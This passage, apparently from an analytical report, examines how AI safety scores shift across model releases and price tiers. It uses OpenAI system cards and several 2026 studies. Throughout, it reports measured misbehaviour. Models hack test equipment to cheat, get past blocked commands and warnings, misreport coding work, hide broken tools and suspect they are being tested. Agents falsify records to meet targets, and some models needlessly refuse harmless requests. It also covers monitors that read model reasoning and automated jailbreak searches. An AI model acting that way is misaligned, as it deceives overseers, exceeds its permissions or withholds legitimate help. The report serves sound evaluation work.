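OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1, twice the usual 0.05, and did not correct for testing many categories. In ten categories with no real change, this would produce up to one false alarm on average. That is reasonable for a first screen, although OpenAI reports no second round with new conversations. The sample must have been large, because a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% is significant at that level only with roughly 80,000 turns per model.

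In a replay of GPT-5.5's conversations, the new model writes only the last reply, so the replay will not show whether Sol tends to steer a conversation somewhere unsafe over twenty turns. The simulated self-harm conversations cover this kind of problem, but they use artificial users.

OpenAI replayed conversations only with Sol, its flagship at the time, so it published no forecasts of how often Terra or Luna would break the rules in ordinary use. It said it was still expanding its use of the method.

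### GPT-6 Luna and Sol against their predecessors

The September update is better documented. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on the two new models to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For many tests, the appendix compares each model with the GPT-5.6 model of the same name. Sol also moved from the flagship tier to a cheaper one between these versions, so its comparison reflects that change too.

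OpenAI found no significant decline for either model on the main test sets for disallowed content, harmful images and simulated mental health conversations. Scores changed more on other tests. Lower is better in every row of the next table.

| Behaviour | Luna, GPT-5.6 → GPT-6 | Sol, GPT-5.6 → GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers on the most severe biology requests | 5.4% → 1.5% | 5.7% → 0.2% |
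| Unsafe answers on dual-use biology requests | 7.4% → 3.8% | 8.9% → 2.0% |
| Needless refusals of harmless biology requests | 1.1% → 4.2% | 1.1% → 3.6% |
| Unsafe answers in cybersecurity chats | 1.4% → 4.9% | 1.7% → 4.3% |
| Attempts to cheat on a hacking exercise | 19.7% → 0% | 59.6% → 0% |
| Misleading claims about coding work | Cut to less than a third | Cut to about an eighth |
| Hiding that a search tool was broken | Cut to just over a third | Cut to about a sixteenth |

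Two tests measure dishonesty. In the coding test, a grader looks for false statements in the model's final message, such as a claim that it completed an action or checked its work when it did not. In the search test, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails if it does not admit this. Both new models were much more honest than their predecessors.

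OpenAI describes these results in the text as ratios, which makes them hard to use. A fall to a third could be from 60% to 20% or from 3% to 1%. Ratios also change a lot with small changes in the lower rate when that rate is close to zero. On 3 September OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the search test at ten times that of GPT-6 Astra. By 29 September, after the test was revised, it gave the rates as 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of almost 50.

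The revisions affected other tests as well. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs on the early September version of one test and 7.3% on the later version. Another test checks that a model does not look for a way past a warning such as "access denied". GPT-5.6 Sol failed the early version 64% of the time. Press reports later gave GPT-6 Sol's failure rate as 64.4%, but that figure almost certainly comes from the revised test, so comparing it with the earlier 64% does not show whether the model improved. OpenAI ran both models on the revised test and found a modest improvement for Sol and a much larger one for Luna.

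GPT-6 Luna became safer on biology partly by refusing more requests. Its refusals of harmless biology requests almost quadrupled, and GPT-6 Sol's more than tripled, which OpenAI calls a modest increase. On a broader mix of topics, OpenAI found that all the GPT-6 models refused fewer harmless requests than the earlier generation. It still warns that some of Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

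Both models got worse on chats about cybersecurity. OpenAI compares them with GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the declines as modest. Luna's unsafe rate was 3.5 points higher than its own predecessor's, or three and a half times as high. If the scores are simple shares of safe answers, that rise would be statistically significant with about 190 independent prompts per version, and the best estimate is well outside a 2-point margin. OpenAI notes that other safeguards stand between the model's answer and the user.

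One table in the appendix does include confidence intervals. It shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts each model resisted, and the intervals are about as wide as 400 prompts per category would produce.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |
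| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 89.5% (86.0–92.2) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 90.5% (87.1–93.1) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

The table has no column for GPT-5.6 Luna, so it doesn't show how much Luna improved. Even Sol's gains are probably exaggerated, because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to break its earlier models. Prompts selected because they defeat an old model will make almost any new one look better. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that a new model had learned that attacker's tricks, but these prompts were also selected because they defeated earlier models.

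The comparison between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is less prone to this problem because neither model was the original target of the attacks. Sol resisted clearly more attacks than Luna in three categories, Luna resisted clearly more on cybersecurity (p = 0.003), and the two were about equal on severe violence.

### Where the cheaper model behaved better

GPT-5.6 Luna misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, on several tests.

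| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to cheat on a hacking exercise | 59.6% | 19.7% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Unsafe messages in simulated self-harm conversations, July | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| Harmful outcome in workplace tasks, usual instructions | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Harmful outcome in workplace tasks, without those instructions | 18.8% | 19.7% |
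| Unsafe answers on gore, July | 29.2% | 41.5% |
| Failed to avoid overwriting a user's changes | 17% | 27% |

The widest gap is on the hacking exercise. OpenAI took very hard problems in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden text. It then planted a second text, one that was easier to retrieve, in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. Sol attacked the equipment three times as often as Luna.

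Luna may have been more restrained or just less capable. About half of its attempts succeeded, compared with nearly nine in ten of Sol's. A model that struggles to break into the equipment may also be less likely to recognise this as an option. OpenAI ran the exercise without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so neither rate describes normal use.

Ability is a less obvious explanation for the self-harm result, because those conversations require no technical skill. The smaller differences could be chance, since OpenAI gives no sample sizes for them. The results also don't follow the order of price. Terra, the middle tier, did better than both Sol and Luna in the self-harm conversations, with 5.3% of messages unsafe, and in the workplace tasks, with harmful outcomes in 5.7% of cases under the usual instructions. These instructions specify when the model should ask for the user's approval,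 and they reduced Luna's rate of harmful outcomes far more than switching to Sol would have.

### Flags in coding traffic

OpenAI also replays its employees' coding sessions. This is harder than replaying a chat, because a coding agent runs commands that change files and other systems. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate those systems' responses. In the July card, a grader shown one real and one simulated session misidentified the real one 42% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

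An AI monitor reads the model's reasoning and rates the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way more often than GPT-5.5, and attributed the increase partly to the new model's greater persistence.

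In September, OpenAI ran the same 50,319 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The monitor gave 66 flags at severity 3 to the old model and 42 to the new one, a reduction of 36%. OpenAI does not give a significance test, but the counts are enough for one. If the monitor flagged no task for both models, there were 66 + 42 = 108 flips, and the matched test gives:

z = (66 − 42) / √108 = 2.3

Any task flagged for both models would leave the top of the fraction unchanged and make the bottom smaller, so z would be larger. With 20 such tasks, 68 flips would remain and z would be 2.9. So z is at least 2.3, and the p-value is at most 0.021, or 0.027 with exact coin-toss probabilities. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that each has at most one severe flag. If several tasks came from one employee or project, the evidence could be weaker.

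The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction, with a 95% interval for the reduction of about 6% to 57%. Astra's own simulation showed 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the interval is too wide to conclude that the flagship improved more than the cheaper tier. The evidence is far stronger for milder behaviour, at severity 1 or 2, which the monitor flagged in 19.67% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.80% for GPT-6 Sol. Within that total, however, flags for moving data where it should not go increased.

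GPT-6 Sol also showed signs of suspecting a test in 4.76% of sessions, compared with 2.56% for its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the models voiced this suspicion, severe flags still fell by about 37%. Those tasks therefore don't fully explain the drop, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

### Tests that left Luna out

The simulation of coding traffic included Astra and Sol but not Luna, and OpenAI doesn't say why. Several other tests have similar gaps.

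| Card and test | What is missing | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July, replayed conversations | Terra and Luna | OpenAI was still expanding use of the method |
| July, control over written reasoning | Luna | None |
| August, table of hidden-instruction attacks | Luna | None |
| September, replayed coding tasks | Luna | None |
| September, control over written reasoning | Luna | Consistency with earlier cards |
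| September, table of fixed jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna as a baseline | None |
| September, one of three cybersecurity tests | GPT-5.6 Luna as a baseline | None |
| September, most dangerous biology skills | Luna | Scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier biology tests |

The reasoning tests measure whether a model can follow instructions about how it writes its private reasoning. A model that is good at this might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning. In July, OpenAI found that Sol had more of this control than GPT-5.5, while Terra had about as little as earlier models. Smaller models may well pose less of this risk, but Terra's result does not establish that Luna does.

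OpenAI writes that Sol and Luna both performed on par with earlier Instant models on the attacks in August, which hide instructions in the output of connected tools. The table beside that sentence has a score only for Sol.

Skipping the most advanced biology tests is reasonable, because a model that lacks the basic skills is unlikely to have the advanced ones. The same reasoning does not apply to honesty or caution, because a weaker model can misreport its work as easily as a stronger one. Luna's dishonesty fell by a smaller factor than Sol's in September, so the coding simulation, which also detects deception, would have been especially useful for Luna.

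### Sol from September to November

OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Sol with its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the failure rate on a safety stress test for computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%, and the share of cases in which the model tried to get past a warning fell from 64.4% to 23.5%. Astra's rates were lower still, at 2.4% and 17.4%. The report has no error bars, but changes this large would be significant with fewer than 50 independent cases per version. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* adds that the factual error rate on difficult prompts at low reasoning effort fell from 11.4% to 7.7%.

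The flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, changed in the opposite direction at the same time. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI withdrew it before release because it had become worse at staying within the limits that users set. Two models of the same generation can therefore change in opposite directions, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

OpenAI used different baselines for skills and safety when it released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the model's skills with those of GPT-6.1 Sol, and reports a gain of 5.3 points on a test of professional work. The summary in the system card compares the safety of both new models with that of GPT-6 Astra. According to passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known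 obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting what they refuse.

A Sol customer can't tell from "similar to GPT-6 Astra" whether GPT-6.2 Sol is better or worse than GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol was already within 2 points of Astra on the computer-use test and about 6 points behind on warnings, so the description would fit whether GPT-6.2 Sol closed those gaps, stayed where it was or slipped a little. The omitted obstacles are more worrying, because accurate reporting had been one of the clearest improvements in GPT-6 Sol.

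A week later OpenAI introduced a version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, called simply GPT-6.2. A Russian news report, *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026), puts its compliance with the rules for teenage users at 91% to 94%, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. A Polish report, Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, notes slightly more needless refusals on difficult prompts. It also reports better results than GPT-6 Sol on harmful images, except for a small decline on extremism.

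The sources conflict on whether these results belong to Sol's tier. Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* identifies the chat model as GPT-6.2 Sol. But Geekweek reports that the chat model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for the ability to improve AI systems, and in the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach that level. Until OpenAI clarifies which model runs in ChatGPT, a tester should not record the chat results as a change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol.

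## How much safety scores usually move from one release to the next

Outside researchers can avoid the mismatched baselines in OpenAI's reports by giving the same test to several generations of a model. In these studies, safety scores on difficult prompts typically move by about 5 to 10 percentage points between releases, and they get worse almost as often as they get better. Most of the studies don't compare models by price or tier, so they can't show whether cheaper models drift more.

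### Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model lines on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Every model answered each question in three prompt templates: one plain, one with explicit instructions about role and answer format, and one that asked for reasoning first. A model's score on a benchmark is its average over the three templates.

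Four model lines, each updated twice and measured on five benchmarks, give 40 score changes. Their average size, ignoring direction, was 8.0 points, and 19 were declines.

To see how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models that had not changed. For each benchmark and template, they pooled the three generations' answers into one rate of correct answers, then drew random scores for each generation from that rate. The average change was 2.2 points over 5,000 simulations, and it exceeded 3.3 points in only about 1 in 1,000 of them.

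Fan and colleagues present this as a description of how large the drift was, not as a significance test. The simulation treats the three templates as independent although they contain the same 200 questions, which makes the noise look too small. It also ignores that every generation answered the same questions, which makes the noise look too large. Even if the extra templates added no information, the simulated change would be only √3 times larger, or about 3.8 points, which is less than half the observed change. The researchers kept only the totals, so a matched test of their results is impossible.

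The 8-point average somewhat overstates how much safety scores usually change. Half of the 40 changes were smaller than 5.7 points, and the four larger than 20 points were all on truthfulness or social bias. The average change on the two safety benchmarks was 6.4 points, and 7 of those 16 changes were declines.

| Line | Recognising toxic text, % correct over three generations | Deciding whether to refuse, % correct over three generations |
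| --- | --- | --- |
| Yi | 47.3 → 56.8 → 69.8 | 51.6 → 65.2 → 74.7 |
| Qwen | 71.3 → 66.0 → 61.7 | 74.2 → 65.5 → 63.7 |
| Mistral | 68.2 → 63.0 → 69.5 | 73.5 → 70.2 → 70.6 |
| Gemma | 62.7 → 68.3 → 69.8 | 64.2 → 77.8 → 77.0 |

Of the four, Qwen had the best scores on both benchmarks in the first generation, but a buyer who chose it for those results and kept updating would have had the worst scores on both by the third.

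Models make yes-or-no judgements on these benchmarks, and Fan and colleagues compared those judgements with rule-based labels. A model that correctly answers that it should refuse a request might still comply with it, so the scores are only indirect evidence about behaviour. The models are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form. Three of the eight updates changed the model's size as well as its generation, but leaving them out lowers the average change only from 8.0 to 7.7 points.

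### Eight multimodal models and their refusals

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used human raters to assess responses from multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Twenty-six red teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical conduct. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only equivalents.

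Four models answered all the prompts in the first phase, and their successors answered the same prompts in the second. Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack success rates below come from the paper's full table, which conflicts with some figures in its main text. These rates match the share of ratings that were 2 (mildly harmful) or higher. The next column, calculated from the paper's rating counts, shows the share that were 3 (moderately harmful) or higher.

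| Update | Attack success | Rated at least moderately harmful | Default refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

The attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. Claude's rise may be closer to 8 points, because the older model's rate is 10.7%, not 9%, when calculated from the rating counts.

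A default refusal is a stock reply such as "I can't help with that", and it always falls in the lowest harm category. GPT-4o relied heavily on these replies, while GPT-5 almost always engaged with the prompt. Most of GPT-5's replies were harmless, but a substantive reply gives raters more to object to than a stock refusal does. Excluding default refusals, 52% of GPT-4o's ratings were for at least mild harm, compared with 27% of GPT-5's. That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because GPT-5 also answered the prompts that GPT-4o had refused.

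GPT's increase is entirely in the "mildly harmful" category, which the rating scale defines as minor or negligible. That category grew from 4% to 14% of ratings, while every more serious category except "moderately harmful" shrank. Excluding "mildly harmful" ratings, GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o. The newer Claude model did worse than its predecessor with or without those ratings, but its increase was smaller without them, at 2.5 points.

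The change of raters is a bigger problem. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve rated the second, and the paper's total of 29 implies that nobody rated both. If the second panel was quicker to call a reply mildly harmful, GPT and Claude could appear to get worse even if the models hadn't changed. Ford and colleagues tested the differences with a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters. They found more harm from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than from their predecessors on prompts with images, but less from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on text alone. Without any raters in common, however, this analysis can't fully separate the effect of changing the AI models from the effect of changing the raters.

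Pixtral's improvement has another possible cause, because its successor was a much larger model.

### Four generations of Gemma

A fixed set of prompts tests a new model only against old attacks, but real attackers adapt. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, therefore used an automated search to develop new attacks against each generation of Google's Gemma. The search began with 400 harmful requests, repeatedly changed their wording and framing, and kept the most successful versions. A small Llama model graded the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply was both harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per generation.

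| Attack success | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the search, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Original requests, without the search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to push into harmful output than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the safest. All three runs against Gemma 3 had success rates between 32.9% and 35.2%, higher than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

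Three runs per model are too few for a significant result, however consistent they are. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits separate the high results completely from the low ones. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The first version of the paper gave p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra traced to a coding error. The corrected version, from November 2026, contains no claim of significance. It also no longer counts every non-refusal as a success, which had inflated the rates by two to three times.

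The original requests are stronger evidence than the search. Rates of 5.2% and 11.3% correspond to about 21 and 45 successes out of 400, and a two-proportion test gives z = 3.1 and p = 0.002. The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is at least as clear. So Gemma 3 probably was less safe on these requests, provided the grader was equally accurate for both models. Equal accuracy is uncertain, because a larger Llama model confirmed only 34 of 46 replies that the small one had labelled harmful.

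Mitra suspects that adding image support to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 accepts images too, so any such damage was avoidable. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and outsiders don't know how Google changed the training.

From Gemma 1 to Gemma 4, the overall attack success rate fell from 21% to 12%, but the rate for misinformation rose from 7% to 53%. The 53% figure is only a rough estimate because results varied widely between runs. Still, a company worried mainly about misinformation would have little reason to treat Gemma 4 as the safer model.

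Attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another. Attacks developed against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model, but no set developed against an older or newer generation succeeded more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A tester who only replayed the Gemma 2 attacks would have concluded that Gemma 3 was far safer, but a new search for attacks showed that it was considerably easier to attack than Gemma 2. OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Sol may be biased in the same way.

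### Which declines are statistically solid

Fan's audit and Mitra's search results are descriptive, and Ford's tests are hard to interpret because the raters changed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave models 40 workplace scenarios in which honest work might not meet a performance target, and worded each scenario in two ways. In one scenario, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. The misconduct rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke the rules to reach the target, for example by altering patient records.

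Li and colleagues compared nine newer models with earlier ones from the same families, using the same scenarios and the same panel of AI graders. The misconduct rate rose in four families and fell in five. The average change was 8.4 points, close to the figure in Fan's audit, but part of the change is noise because there were only 40 scenarios.

Two of the nine changes in the misconduct rate were statistically significant, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1 and 5.5. After a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, Grok's rise is still clear and GPT's is borderline. Most of the other results are too imprecise to show that the rate stayed stable. For GLM, a Chinese model family, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 9. When Li and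 colleagues measured the average severity of the misconduct instead of its frequency, GLM, MiniMax and Gemini all improved significantly.

An update can also make a model more cautious without making it better at spotting danger. *RefusalBench* found no detectable change in biology refusals between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. With Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, but the model got no better at identifying dual-use requests.

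### The longer trend

Some updates bring large improvements. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on 812 combinations of task and agent software. The old version was compromised at least once in 310 combinations where the new one was not, and the reverse happened in only five. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the corresponding counts were 227 and seven. The paper presents these counts as descriptive, and the combinations aren't independent because many share a task, but chance is still very unlikely to explain such one-sided results.

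Over several years, newer models tend to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Models released later tended to violate medical ethics less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. (A value of −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one, and 0 would mean no trend.) Among closed models alone the correlation was −0.40, which is significant but weak enough that a newer model can still be less safe than an older one. The decline in violations was steady for Claude and GPT, but weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen.

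In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) make the best case that safety behaviour is stable. They audited 21 open models and found that refusal and harmful compliance varied less within a model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, unsafe output on one benchmark stayed below 0.12%, while needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. They conclude that one version is reasonably representative of its family.

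That conclusion is more useful for choosing between families than for checking an update. Harmful compliance was so close to zero that any difference would have been hard to see, and harder prompts might have revealed one. With only a few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant either (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Al Hasan and Biswas did not run an equivalence test, so their results can't show that any update stayed within a declared margin.

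In Fan's audit, 5 of the 16 changes on the safety benchmarks were declines of more than 2 points, so a buyer who sets a 2-point margin should expect some ordinary updates to fail. Confirming such declines takes a larger sample than most of these studies used. An unmatched test needs roughly 1,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 67% to 61%, which is about the average change on those benchmarks. That is five times as many prompts as Fan and colleagues took from each benchmark.

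## Whether the cheaper tier is less safe, and whether updates change that

Two 2026 studies compare flagships with cheaper models from the same providers over several generations, one on how often they write insecure code and the other on how much they flatter the user. In the code study, cheaper models did worse than their flagships more often than better. But in both studies, Google's two tiers switched order between generations, in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on code security but better on flattery.

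### Code that works and code that is also secure

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families: OpenAI's, Google's and five whose weights anyone can download. They covered three generations (which they call "stages") of each family and included a cheaper or smaller model wherever the family had one. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, 380,800 in total.

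The tasks come from the *CWEval* benchmark (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025). Each task asks for a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python, and carries a security risk that the prompt doesn't mention. In one, the function must redirect a visitor to a user-supplied web address, and careless code could send the visitor to an attacker's site. One set of tests checks that the function works. A second set runs it on hostile input and checks for unsafe outcomes, such as reading memory it shouldn't or exceeding a time limit. Earlier security benchmarks mostly scanned code for known insecure patterns, so they could miss a flaw written in an unfamiliar way. They also didn't check that the code worked, so code that did nothing could pass as secure.

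Santos de Moura and colleagues define the gap as the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. If 90 of a model's 100 programs work and 60 of those are also secure, the gap is 30 percentage points. The 30 programs that work but are insecure are dangerous because a developer who runs only ordinary tests will accept them.

The researchers calculate the gap for one attempt and for fifty. With fifty attempts, a model succeeds on a task if at least one of its fifty programs passes. If only 5 of its 100 programs are secure, a random selection of fifty will include at least one secure program 97% of the time. The fifty-attempt gap therefore shows whether a model can write a secure version at all, and the one-attempt gap shows what a developer usually gets.

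To compare two tiers, the researchers calculate each model's gap on every task and fit a regression:

gap on a task = a + β × (1 for the cheaper model, 0 for the flagship) + noise

a is the flagship's average gap, and β is how much wider the cheaper model's average gap is. Both models did the same 119 tasks, so β is the average of the differences between their gaps on each task. The method, generalised estimating equations, clusters the results by task and bases the standard error on how much those differences vary across tasks.

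### How the tiers compared

The table shows β in percentage points. A positive number means that the cheaper model had the wider gap and was therefore worse.

| Cheaper model against flagship | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro | +4.5 (p = 0.126) | +8.4 (p = 0.018) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro | +8.2 (p < 0.001) | +6.8 (p = 0.010) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.1 Pro | −4.8 (p = 0.022) | −1.5 (p = 0.553) |
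| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | +0.4 (p = 0.835) | +5.3 (p = 0.021) |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | +2.3 (p = 0.098) | +0.2 (p = 0.914) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.3 (p = 0.004) | +4.0 (p = 0.012) |
| Qwen 3 30B, 235B | +1.0 (p = 0.647) | +9.8 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B, 480B | −2.9 (p = 0.162) | −1.0 (p = 0.737) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, 397B | −0.4 (p = 0.774) | −0.5 (p = 0.829) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | +5.9 (p = 0.017) | +4.2 (p = 0.075) |
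| GLM 4.7 Flash, GLM 4.7 | +1.9 (p = 0.283) | −1.5 (p = 0.416) |

The tiers did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons. The cheaper model was worse in eight of the other nine.

That count slightly overstates the evidence, because the 22 comparisons are 11 pairs of models measured twice. The cheaper model was significantly worse on at least one measure in six pairs and better in one. The researchers also used the ordinary 5% level for every test. After a false-discovery correction for 22 tests, only three results remain significant, and the cheaper model is worse in all of them: Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with one attempt, and the smaller Qwen 3 with fifty. Gemini 3.7 Flash's lead over its flagship is no longer significant.

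The other results don't show that the tiers are equally secure. Judging by the p-values, a difference had to be at least 4 to 8 points for most of the one-attempt tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the 95% interval runs from about 1 point better than its flagship to 10 points worse.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that the penalty for choosing a cheaper model shrinks as model families evolve. They base this mostly on the fifty-attempt results, in which the average penalty fell from 7.8 points to 2.0 and then to 0.7 across the three families with a cheaper model at every stage. With one attempt, it rose from 2.0 to 2.5 and then fell to 0.4, but the last figure averages a 6-point penalty for Luna with a 5-point advantage for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers did not test either trend.

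### Did Luna lose security?

Luna wrote less secure code than Sol, but that does not show Luna was worse than the model before it. Combining the study's estimates for the two tiers gives each OpenAI model's approximate gap with one attempt.

| Tier | First stage | Second stage | Newest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | GPT-4o, 30% | GPT-5, 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% |
| Cheaper | GPT-4o mini, 31% | GPT-5 mini, 12% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 19% |

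The researchers write that the cheaper tier lost security between GPT-5 mini and Luna while the flagship held steady. On these figures, the cheaper tier's gap grew by about 7 points and the flagship's by about 3. The researchers did not test either change for statistical significance. They tested GPT-5 and Sol only against GPT-4o, and ran no tests between stages for the cheaper tier.

The published numbers allow a rough test of whether the cheaper tier fell further than the flagship. The difference between the tiers grew by 4.0 points, from 2.3 to 6.3. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.4 and 2.2 points, which combine to √(1.4² + 2.2²) = 2.6. That gives a z of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.12, so the growth could be due to chance. All four models did the same tasks, so someone with the task-level results could run a more precise test.

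There is some further evidence that Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini. The researchers looked closely at 16 types of security weakness, and Luna did worse on most of them, including at least four by a wide margin. These rates are shares of working programs, so Luna's results can't be explained by its writing more code that works. But several of the types were tested with only one or two tasks.

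The models also ran at different temperatures, Luna at 0.8 and GPT-5 mini at 1, the only value it accepts. A bigger problem is that GPT-5 mini may be the wrong predecessor, since OpenAI matches Luna to its older nano models and Terra to mini. The study includes neither Terra nor any nano model. A customer who moved from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.6 Luna probably did get less secure code, but part of the decline may come from moving down a tier. The study also doesn't cover the later GPT-6 Luna.

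### Google's tiers change places

The evidence that an update changed the order of the tiers is much stronger for Google. With one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was 8.2 points wider than its flagship's, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's was 4.8 points narrower. By the same rough test, this 13-point swing has a z of at least 4.

Gemini 3.7 Flash may have done better than Gemini 3.1 Pro partly because Google had longer to work on it. Flash came out in August 2026, six months after Pro. The study compares the two because it matches models by stage and not by release date.

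The study reports that the two models produced the same share of programs that were both working and secure. If so, Flash's gap is narrower because it wrote fewer working programs overall. For roughly 5 in every 100 programs, Flash's version failed outright where Pro's would have worked but been insecure. This helps developers, who will notice a broken program sooner than an insecure one, but it doesn't mean Flash writes more secure code.

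Gemini 3.1 Pro was also an easy flagship to beat, because it had the widest gap between working and secure programs of any newest-stage flagship, at 28%. Between the first and newest stages, the share of working programs from Google's flagship rose from 69% to 94%. Its share of secure programs rose by almost as much, so the gap stayed about as wide.

### Flattery in Gemini models

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured flattery in eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. In the 350 prompts, the user pressed the model to agree, for instance by demanding praise, claiming expertise to support a false statement, or asking it to approve of something unethical they had already done. Keough ran each prompt with no extra instruction, with a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, and with a long step-by-step procedure for checking the user's claims. This produced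 8,830 responses.

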